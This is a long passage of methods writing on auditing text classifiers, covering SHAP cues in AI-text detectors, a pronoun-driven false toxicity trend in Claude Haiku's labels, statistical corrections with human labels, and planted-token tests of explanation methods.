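The phrase "such as" appears in the descriptions of both an AI feature (+0.49) and a human one (−1.23), as does the word "article" (+0.52 and −0.82). The features in each pair presumably respond to different contexts that the descriptions leave out. When Dugan and colleagues checked some of the descriptions, about half were almost exactly right and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

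A comma at the start of a line was the strongest feature for the human label in another version of the detector (−1.56). *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) had already reported these commas in COLING's human texts and described them as probably a side effect of preparing the data. People rarely begin a line with a comma, so the cue would be almost useless on other text. The stray line breaks before these commas may also have raised the human texts' paragraph counts, which Pudasaini and colleagues' COLING detectors relied on.

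Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on reviews of scientific papers, and the important features were quite different. For reviews by GPT-4o, the features included requests for more information, the word "potential", and double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 AI reviews and 11 human ones. For reviews by Llama 3.1, the features included the word "thorough" and numbered lists. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector trained on the Llama reviews caught nearly all of them but only 30% of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

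Even two detectors trained on the same reviews can use a word in opposite ways. "Might" pushed towards "AI" in one detector trained on the GPT-4o reviews (+0.29) and towards "human" in another (−0.33), although both were almost perfect on reviews of that kind. The two features may respond to different uses of "might", or the sign may depend on the other features in each classifier, because a classifier can give a word either sign when other features carry much of the same information.

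### Repeating the explanation where the label will be used

An auditor should run the explanation again on texts from the setting where people will use the label, without retraining the classifier. Suppose a detector's maker ran the explanation on essays, and a university wants to use the detector on lab reports. The auditor should compare how often each important cue occurs in the essays and in the lab reports, how large its effect is in each, and which label it favors.

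The direction is easy to get wrong because SHAP measures each effect against a set of reference texts. In a classifier that simply adds up weighted measurements, the SHAP value is

weight × (value in this text − average value in the reference texts)

Suppose each extra paragraph lowers a classifier's "AI" score by 0.02. The average text has about 21 paragraphs in PAN CLEF and 5 in COLING. For the same classifier and the same 10-paragraph text, the sign of paragraph count's contribution depends on which average is the baseline. The contribution is −0.02 × (10 − 21) = +0.22 against the PAN CLEF average and −0.02 × (10 − 5) = −0.10 against the COLING average.

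An auditor can avoid this mistake by using the same reference texts for both collections, or by calculating r as Skurla and colleagues did. In the paragraph example, r is −1 with either reference set, because more paragraphs always lower the score. A large average effect with r close to zero may mean that the cue raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others, as "sick" did.

None of this requires gold labels, but finding out whether the detector is right does. To estimate its false-positive rate on lab reports, the university could run it on reports from before 2020, which are almost certainly human-written, and measure the share it flags. The estimate may be wrong if students' writing or the assignments have changed since then, so the auditor should check that the important cues are about as common in the old reports as in the new ones.

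## How can a hidden cue change the conclusions drawn from a label?

A university can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags lab reports by running it on old ones. Researchers who use labels to study a trend also need to know whether errors are more common at one end of it. If they are, the labels can show a rise that never happened. Yue and Vance found such a rise when they used Claude Haiku 5.5 to measure toxicity in 1.25 million news comments, and they traced most of it to the word "you".

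### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw will switch off Perspective on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 50 used Perspective to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still compare new tools with it on those texts.

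Many users will turn to general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for forum software, one user asks whether to do this and another says yes. A language model needs only a written definition of toxicity, but a better definition may not correct its errors. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. None of the systems agreed reliably with raters from those groups. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

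Perspective's scores also underlie some well-known claims about online conversation. Yue and Vance cite a 2024 study that scored about 500 million comments and found that longer conversations were more toxic on eight platforms. The researchers checked this with two other classifiers, but not with human labels. Anyone who repeats such a study after 2026 will need a different classifier, which may give a different result.

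### A rise that the raters did not report

Yue and Vance rebuilt the reply threads in the Civil Comments data. A comment that starts a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on. They then fitted a straight line to the labels to see how toxicity changes with depth. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the crowd raters' gold labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's labels. Over five levels, that is a fall of 0.6 points or a rise of 4.7, compared with the 7.6% of all comments that the raters called toxic.

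A researcher who had only Haiku's labels would probably report that online arguments escalate. Yue and Vance drew repeated samples and checked whether Haiku's labels and the raters' led to the same conclusion (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither). The conclusions differed in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments and in every sample of 50,000. Larger samples made the problem worse because they narrowed the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

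The cause is Haiku's sensitivity to "you" and other second-person words, which led it to flag 51% of non-toxic comments with four or more of them but only 12% of those with none. These words are more common in replies because people tend to address the person they are answering. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at depth 6 or more.

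Some invented rates show how this creates a trend. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12% of non-toxic comments without "you" and 40% of those with it, at every depth. The share of non-toxic comments that it flags is then

at the start of a thread: 0.77 × 12% + 0.23 × 40% = 18%

six or more replies down: 0.39 × 12% + 0.61 × 40% = 29%

The share rises by 11 points, although none of these comments is toxic.

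Haiku's real labels fit this account. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' went from +1.05 to −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comment length doesn't explain the pattern, because Haiku flagged more comments with "you" within each of five length bands.

Another possibility is that Haiku detects rudeness that the raters missed. They did miss some, since none of them called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though many people would. But a separate group of raters, who saw the comment being answered, also found slightly less toxicity in deeper replies. Among the non-toxic comments, the share that at least one rater marked as an attack on an identity group does rise with depth (+0.12 points per level), as does the share that the platform's moderators rejected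 (+0.25). Some kinds of hostility may therefore increase a little in deep replies, but these rises are at most a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false positives.

### Changing "you" to "they"

Comments that address someone may also be more likely to contain questions or disagreement, and Haiku's labels could depend on those instead. To separate the effect of the pronoun from the effects of these other features, Yue and Vance used a form of term probing. They took the threads under 5% of the articles, changed "you" to "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that addressed someone, and had the models label both versions. The table gives the distortion (the model's trend minus the raters' trend) in points per level. Sonnet 5.5 is a larger model from the same company as Haiku.

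| | Haiku, original | Haiku, rewritten | Sonnet, original | Sonnet, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | +1.23 | +0.40 | +1.43 | +0.38 |
| Comparing only comments in the same thread | +0.75 | 0.00 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

The change removed two thirds of Haiku's distortion overall and all of it within threads. Replacing one second-person word lowered Haiku's false-positive rate by 4.8 points, and replacing three lowered it by 13 points. Conversely, changing "they" to "you" in non-toxic replies that had addressed nobody raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

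Swapping pronouns by a mechanical rule can produce ungrammatical text such as "I bet them're wrong", so Yue and Vance also had Sonnet paraphrase some comments twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Among non-toxic replies at depth 2 or more, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions, so bad grammar can't account for the effect.

The experiment doesn't explain why a third of Haiku's overall distortion remained after the edits. It also doesn't explain why removing "you" had a larger effect in replies at depth 2 or more (8.9 points) than at the start of a thread (2.9 points), although the comments contained about the same number of such words. Yue and Vance plausibly suggest that "you" deep in a thread usually means the person being answered. But adding "you" raised the flag rate by about 5 points in both places, so the pronoun alone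 doesn't explain the difference.

People didn't rate the edited comments, and "You're lecturing a fence post" may really be ruder than "They're lecturing a fence post". The edits also reduced the share of toxic comments that Haiku flagged from 74% to 65%. Second-person address therefore helps Haiku recognise real insults as well as causing false positives.

Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased its distortion among replies from +1.29 to +1.59. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting both removed only 25% of the distortion, so Haiku must also respond to something else in these exchanges. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the distortion, by 0.26, and letting it reason before answering increased it by 0.83.

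### Splitting a measured trend into three parts

Yue and Vance proved that a trend measured with a model's labels is always the sum of three parts:

measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × true trend + F + T

The true trend is the one in the gold labels. TPR is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and FPR is its false-positive rate. The other two terms are

F = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − FPR), summed over the non-toxic comments

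T = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − TPR), summed over the toxic comments

where yᵢ is 1 if the model flags comment i and 0 if it doesn't. For the depth trend, the weight wᵢ is the comment's depth minus the average depth, divided by the sum of the squares of all those differences. Shallow comments therefore have negative weights and deep ones have positive weights. If the model wrongly flags non-toxic comments equally often at every depth, F is zero apart from chance. If it does so more often in deep replies, F is positive. T does the same for toxic comments.

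Haiku's TPR is 0.651 and its FPR is 0.188, so the first part is 0.463 × (−0.12), or about −0.06. From the shares Yue and Vance report, F is about 0.95 and T is about 0.04. The three parts add up to 0.93, and nearly all of it comes from false positives that become more common with depth.

Errors unrelated to depth affect only the first part. They shrink a trend towards zero but can't reverse it as long as the model flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws a similar distinction for business research, where roughly random errors mainly weaken a result and correlated errors can make it wrong no matter how large the sample is.

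F and T also differ between models, so the finding can depend on which model a researcher picks, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) warns. On the same 1.25 million comments, labels from Qwen2.5, a small open model, showed a fall of 0.63 points per level. The model flagged 57% of all comments, and its false positives became less common with depth.

A common correction for imperfect labels is to divide the measured trend by TPR − FPR. This undoes the shrinking, but it also enlarges F and T by the same factor. For Haiku, the "corrected" rise is 2.02 points per level, more than twice the original.

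### Why agreement with humans doesn't rule this out

Researchers usually check a model by comparing its labels with human ones and reporting Cohen's κ (kappa), which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The score depends on how many errors of each kind a model makes, but not on which examples it gets wrong.

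In an invented example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A model flags 80% of the toxic comments. It also flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and this false-positive rate rises by one point per level to 11% at depth 6. The model's κ is 0.58, and the share of comments it flags rises by 0.9 points per level even though the true share of toxic comments is constant. If the model instead flagged 8% of non-toxic comments at every depth, it would make the same number of errors and its κ would still be 0.58, but the share flagged would not change with depth. If the false-positive rate fell from 11% to 5%, the share flagged would fall by 0.9 points per level, again with a κ of 0.58.

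Even with a κ of 0.9, a model that flags as many comments as the raters could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level in the Civil Comments threads. Those extremes assume that every error falls where it distorts the trend most. Real models' errors are less damaging. In six of the seven sets of comments that Yue and Vance analysed, a higher κ tended to go with less distortion of the depth trend. No labeller with a κ of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or made a flat one look significant. Haiku's κ was only 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so a routine check would have given some warning.

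Agreement with the raters is less useful for choosing between similar models. Yue and Vance asked Haiku for ratings from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the raters had. Haiku's κ was then 0.31, higher than the 0.26 for Google's Gemma 3. But toxicity rose by 0.23 points per level when measured with Haiku's labels, whereas it fell by 0.22 with Gemma's, close to the fall of 0.16 with the raters' labels in that sample. Similarly, giving Haiku eight labelled examples raised its κ from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased its distortion by 0.29.

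The problem extends beyond toxicity. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and the models' accuracy explained much less of it than one might expect.

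### Looking for a trend where there shouldn't be one

A placebo statistic, named after the placebo in a drug trial, tests directly for errors that follow the trend. The researcher calculates the same trend using only comments that human raters call non-toxic. The true trend in this group is zero by definition, so any rise in the share the model flags is a rise in false positives.

Haiku's placebo trend was +1.02 points per level. Detoxify's was +0.07 when it flagged as many comments as the raters did, and a single human rater's was +0.01. We need the human figure for comparison because the "non-toxic" comments include some that one rater in four called toxic. If these borderline comments were more common in deep replies, even a careful person's placebo trend would rise.

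The test can also show when a cue does little harm. Yue and Vance ran Haiku on three other collections from Reddit and Gab and one from Wikipedia discussion pages, asking it about the kind of abuse each collection's raters had looked for. It flagged harmless comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than those without. The placebo trend clearly rose only on Gab, by 0.33 points per level. Elsewhere, either the cue was too weak to outweigh other errors, or comments deep in a conversation didn't address people more often.

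Depth is only one example. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether its comments became more toxic after an election. It could have people label random samples of comments from before and after the election, then compare how often the model flags the non-toxic ones in each sample. If that rate rises from 10% to 15%, perhaps because readers now argue with each other more, some of the apparent increase in toxicity is false. The newspaper should also compare the share of toxic comments that the model catches, since the first comparison wouldn't reveal a change in that share.

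### Correcting the trend with a sample of human labels

Human labels can also correct the estimate, provided the researcher controls which comments get them. In design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, every comment has a known, non-zero chance π of going to a human. The researcher then replaces each label with

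g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the human label, g is a prediction of Y based on the model's label and other information, and R is 1 if a person labelled the comment and 0 otherwise.

Suppose g is 0.29 for each of 20 harmless replies, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of going to a human. On average, one does, and the person labels it not toxic. Its corrected value is 0.29 + 20 × (0 − 0.29) = −5.51. This makes no sense as a toxicity score for a single comment, but it corrects for the errors in the 19 unchecked predictions as well as the checked one. Those 19 replies still have 0.29 each, which adds up to 5.51, so the total is zero, as it should be.

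The correction gives the right answer on average however biased the model is, and a better model only makes that answer more precise. In a simulation, Egami and colleagues found that, without a correction, labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, is more likely to send a comment to a human if the comment has a large weight in the trend and if the prediction for it is uncertain. For the depth trend, this favours comments far from the average depth. The method divides each correction by the comment's chance of selection, so favouring some comments doesn't bias the result. In simulations, its intervals for trends were typically three quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning.

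With 250 human labels, the typical margin of error for the depth trend was 1.34 points per level, too wide to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 1,000 labels it was 0.54, narrow enough to do so. With 8,000 it was still 0.16, so the method couldn't distinguish the raters' fall of 0.12 from no trend. Baumann and colleagues found the same drawback in other correction methods, which prevented false discoveries but missed many more real effects.

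The human labels may need correcting too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary raters label a random sample and an expert decide the correct labels for a random part of it. Their method uses the expert's labels to correct the raters' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. When the raters' labels were informative, the method's typical error in tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone.

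Researchers have to choose which human judgement to estimate, because no correction can settle that. In the Civil Comments data, a reply to a toxic comment is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one when the majority vote of all raters determines each comment's label. The figure is 1.63 when one randomly chosen rater labels each comment. A researcher who pays for one rating per comment will get a sound estimate of the second figure, not the first.

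## Do explanations find the cue a classifier is known to use?

Yue and Vance suspected that Haiku responded to "you" and showed it by changing the word. An auditor who relies on a word ranking instead needs the ranking to put such a cue near the top. Nobody can check this on an ordinary classifier, because the full set of cues it uses is unknown. Researchers get around this by training a classifier on data in which a planted token decides the label, confirming that the classifier relies on the token, and checking whether an explanation ranks it first.

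### How to plant a cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this test on methods that score words. Such methods can contradict each other. In one film review, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. A developer could not have told from these scores whether the classifier had linked people's names to a label.

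Their test has five steps:

1. Invent tokens that never occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens decide the label, whatever the text says. The copies make the training data 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and a second classifier of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the planted cue.
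5. Run the explanation methods on the first classifier and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step tests whether the planting worked. The classifiers trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. Only the planted tokens predict the label in these texts, so the classifiers trained on the enlarged data must be using them. On ordinary texts, these classifiers were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than those trained on the original data.

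Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, "#0" or "#1" determines it, but only if a third token is also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" are both present and their order determines the label. The two harder cues imitate real ones, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little without the other words. They planted each cue in short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, on all nine combinations of cue and dataset.

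The accuracy check is less conclusive for the cue that needs a third token. Every test text contains that token, so a classifier that ignored it would also score close to 100%. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues put lone tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Testing the classifier on texts with a lone token would have shown whether this worked. If it didn't work, a method that ranked only "#0" at the top would be right about the classifier but still score lower.

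### One method, very different results

The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked words that are planted tokens. It counts only the top word for a one-token cue and the top two words for a two-token cue, so a method that finds one of two tokens gets 0.5. The table gives the range over the three datasets.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
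|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 |
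| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but combine them differently. Each word has a list of gradients, which the auditor has to turn into one score. If the list is 3, −3, 4, −4, its average is 0, but its length (the square root of the sum of the squares) is about 7.1. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, so a word to which the classifier is very sensitive can score 0. The length avoids this, but it is never negative, so it can't show which label the word favours.

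How well a method finds the cue depends as much on the network. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but usually found only one of the two tokens on the LSTM. Gradient times input found all the single-token cues on the LSTM but did poorly on BERT.

The results of integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For single tokens in the long film reviews, precision for BERT was 0.99 when the baseline was the model's placeholder for a hidden word, and 0.28 when it was the token that fills out short texts. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With LIME, precision for BERT on toxicity comments with a one-token cue rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and hardly changed with more copies.

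Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The results also cover only two kinds of network, and neither is a modern language model. Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for BERT, but an auditor with a different model can't assume that the advice applies. A method that does well on one-token cues may also do badly on longer ones. Gradient times input fell from a perfect score on the LSTM to 0.35 when the cue in the long reviews needed a third token.

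### Making every other word useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, force a classifier to use the planted cue by spoiling the original labels. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then change the text to match the new label. A classifier that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

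With r = 0.5 the original words predict nothing, and any accuracy well above 50% has to come from the planted cue.

In one experiment, researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text and which many researchers had read as a measure of importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

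In a harder version, the articles (words such as "the") in the second half of each review decided the label, and those in the first half were random. The articles that decided the label got 12.0% of the attention, and the random ones got about 12.6%. One likely reason is that the network mixes each word with its neighbours before it calculates attention, so the word after "the" may carry the same information. The attention weights would then describe the network's arithmetic correctly but mislead anyone who read them as a ranking of words by importance.

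Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before auditing the real model, in which developers train models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and check that their chosen method highlights them. For a toxicity classifier, an auditor could retrain a copy on data where an invented surname appears only in toxic comments, then run the planned word ranking on that copy. If the surname doesn't rank near the top, the auditor has little reason to trust the ranking from the real classifier. The auditor could also test the method on real cues, such as the identity terms that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed with edits.

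### Weaker cues and missing ones

A token that always decides the label is easier to find than most real cues. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, call the earlier tests extreme cases and use a subtler cue. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify excerpts from film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews.

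Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the name of the actor from the negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they inserted the name from the positive reviews. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name. Even a rare name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by about four points.

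The name changes the labels of only some reviews, so this set-up can test both whether a method ranks the name first and whether it scores the name higher in those reviews, as a good method should. Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible for the name's effect. They recorded the activity of a few components while the model processed reviews containing the "negative" actor's name, then copied it into runs on the same reviews with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews, so these components carry much of the effect, but not all of it.

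A classifier can also respond to the absence of a cue, which word scores handle badly because there is no word to highlight. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, the methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar imbalance in text. They applied attribution to the internal features of a small GPT-2 model, using pairs of sentences that differed only in a known sentiment signal. Attribution located an inserted signal with an AUC of 0.79, but the AUC for a deleted signal was 0.52, barely above chance.

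### When nobody has told the auditor what to look for

In all these tests the researcher knows which token should come first. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know. They used only images, namely X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images in one class. They counted a classifier as reliant on the cue if adding it to other images made the classifier assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it did so for less than 10%.

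They then compared heat maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's output, with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical. When a classifier relied on the tag, its maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88. A normal classifier's maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 on the same tagged images, although it ignored the tag. With one method, the maps for dog photographs were closer to the ideal for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A map that highlights the tag therefore gives an auditor little reason to conclude that the classifier used it.

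An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without it. On these images, the similarity between the tag-reliant and normal classifiers' maps ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. For three of the four methods it was 0.42 or less, which Adebayo and colleagues elsewhere describe as roughly weak, so the maps did differ. They nevertheless conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. To interpret the difference, we would need to know how much the maps of two normal classifiers differ.

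Their study of 200 people is easier to interpret. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend using the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible planted cues. The table gives the median ratings.

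| Explanation | No warning, normal | No warning, reliant | Warning, normal | Warning, reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept vectors lowered the median rating of the reliant classifier from 4 to 3, a neutral rating that would not lead anyone to withdraw it. Only people who had the warning and saw concept vectors tended to reject it. The crowd workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup study also had no warning but did better. However, they saw two classifiers side by side, and they were reading words, where a problem like "posting" is easier to recognise than a slightly blurred lawn in an image.

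Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors who want to confirm that a classifier uses a suspected cue to explain inputs that contain the cue, and to explain the score for the label it is supposed to favour. This advice also applies to text.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They also worked only with images, which were computer-generated shapes. For each planted cue, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained another program to identify from an explanation which kind of classifier it came from. They tested this program on explanations from classifiers not used in its training, where 50% accuracy would mean that the explanations contained no usable information.

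With heat maps from integrated gradients, the program was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a different class, where a person would see nothing odd. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, since heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the earlier study's measure for known cues and perfect ones scored 1.

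This result doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know the cue. The program learned from 70 classifiers that relied on the cue it had to detect, and anyone who could build those classifiers would already know what to look for. The program may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the cue. The two studies are compatible because explanations can contain information that the person reading them can't use.

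### Unfairness as a known answer

Tests with planted tokens give a certain answer, but the problem is artificial. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a real problem, the sensitivity of hate-speech classifiers to the group a comment mentions. They compared 16 variants of explanation methods on BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained for the task, and on three Llama and Qwen language models, which they only asked whether a comment was toxic. Their two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, both come from the Civil Comments archive, so the second is not an independent check.

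Their known answer comes from swapping groups. For each comment they replaced the words for one group with words for the others and calculated

unfairness(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups|

where f is the probability of the label that the classifier originally chose and x′ is the comment after a swap. In the invented parking sentence, "Muslim" scored 0.70 and "Christian" 0.56. If "Jewish" scores 0.60, the average of the other two is 0.58 and the unfairness is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. For real comments about race, the average was 3.2 points for BERT and 2.6 for Qwen3-4B.

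An explanation passes the test if it gives the group words large scores in the comments with high unfairness. Wang and colleagues took the largest score on any group word in each comment and correlated it with the comment's unfairness. They did this separately for each group and each predicted label, then averaged the sizes of the correlations. These are the results for race in Civil Comments:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
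|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Using the length instead of the average helps here, as it did with planted tokens. The best methods work fairly well on BERT but much less well on Qwen3-4B, where even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness.

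Occlusion's success is not very surprising, since deleting "Muslim" and replacing it with "Christian" are similar experiments. An auditor who has a list of group words could skip the explanation and do the swap. Explanations would be more useful if they worked with an incomplete list, and some evidence suggests they do. For gender, Wang and colleagues scored only a few pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and the correlations barely fell.

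They also compared explanations with a language model's own judgement. When they asked Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answers, it said yes for 86 out of 4,000. Those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest, at 0.07 points compared with 2.59. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, flagging 399 of the same predictions with an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on group words separated them more clearly, with an average of 5.02 points for the flagged half and 0.09 for the other half.

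That last contrast may have a simpler cause. When a classifier gives a label a probability near 1, gradients are small and swaps have little effect, so the large gradients may partly mark low-confidence predictions. Comparing the gradient results with a ranking by uncertainty alone would show how much the explanation adds.

Popular ways of choosing an explanation method didn't predict which would work. On BERT, integrated gradients passed a standard deletion test more easily with averages than with lengths, but lengths were better at finding unfair predictions. Six annotators used explanations of 48 predictions to rate how biased each prediction seemed. They found one gradient-based method the easiest to interpret, but their ratings with it had a correlation of only 0.12 with measured unfairness, compared with 0.43 when they used the absolute size of occlusion scores.

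### Using explanations in training

An explanation that finds unfair predictions might also help to prevent them. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise

error on the task + α × (average score on group words)

where α sets how heavily the training penalises reliance on those words. They chose α by balancing accuracy against fairness on held-out comments.

The penalty helped, though not on every measure. With integrated gradients, it lowered BERT's average unfairness on race from 3.6 points to 3.0. The share of toxic comments BERT missed had differed by 8.9 points between comments about black people and comments about white people, and the penalty cut that gap to 2.1. But the gap in false-positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3, even in the version chosen to keep that gap small. Accuracy fell by about a point or less. Across models and datasets, the gap in missed comments shrank most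 consistently.

Training on copies of the comments with the groups swapped reduced unfairness more. It cut BERT's average unfairness on race to about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the better of two penalties based on gradient times input. However, it also widened the gap in missed toxic comments from 10 points to 18. Combining the swapped copies with a penalty reduced average unfairness to 0.001. Wang and colleagues don't give the combination's accuracy, and without it this figure means little, because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an unfairness of zero.

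Penalising an explanation could also make a classifier's reliance on group words harder to detect without removing it. To check, the researchers repeated the detection test on the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most methods based on length still found the unfair predictions. Attention became considerably worse at finding them, especially in models retrained with a penalty on attention to group words.

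### Why explanations failed to pick the fairer model

The third experiment tested whether explanations could rank versions of a model by unfairness. Wang and colleagues had seven versions of each BERT or RoBERTa classifier, most trained with a method for reducing bias, and four versions of each language model that differed only in the prompt. They ranked the versions by the average explanation score on group words in a held-out sample, then compared the ranking with unfairness on the test comments.

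No explanation method was consistently good at judging which versions of a model were fairer, though some did well in particular cases, such as the length of the gradient for race and religion in BERT. For the language models, measuring unfairness directly on the held-out sample of 200 to 500 comments put the versions in exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 1, and was also the most reliable way to identify the fairest version.

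An invented example shows how a method can find the unfair predictions within each classifier and still choose the wrong classifier:

| | Score on the group word | Unfairness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, three comments | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Classifier A, average | 0.4 | 4 |
| Classifier B, three comments | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Classifier B, average | 1.0 | 2 |

Within each classifier the correlation is perfect. But A has the lower average score, so an auditor who picked the classifier that appeared to rely least on group words would pick A, which is twice as unfair. Comparing averages depends on the scale of the scores, which a correlation does not measure.

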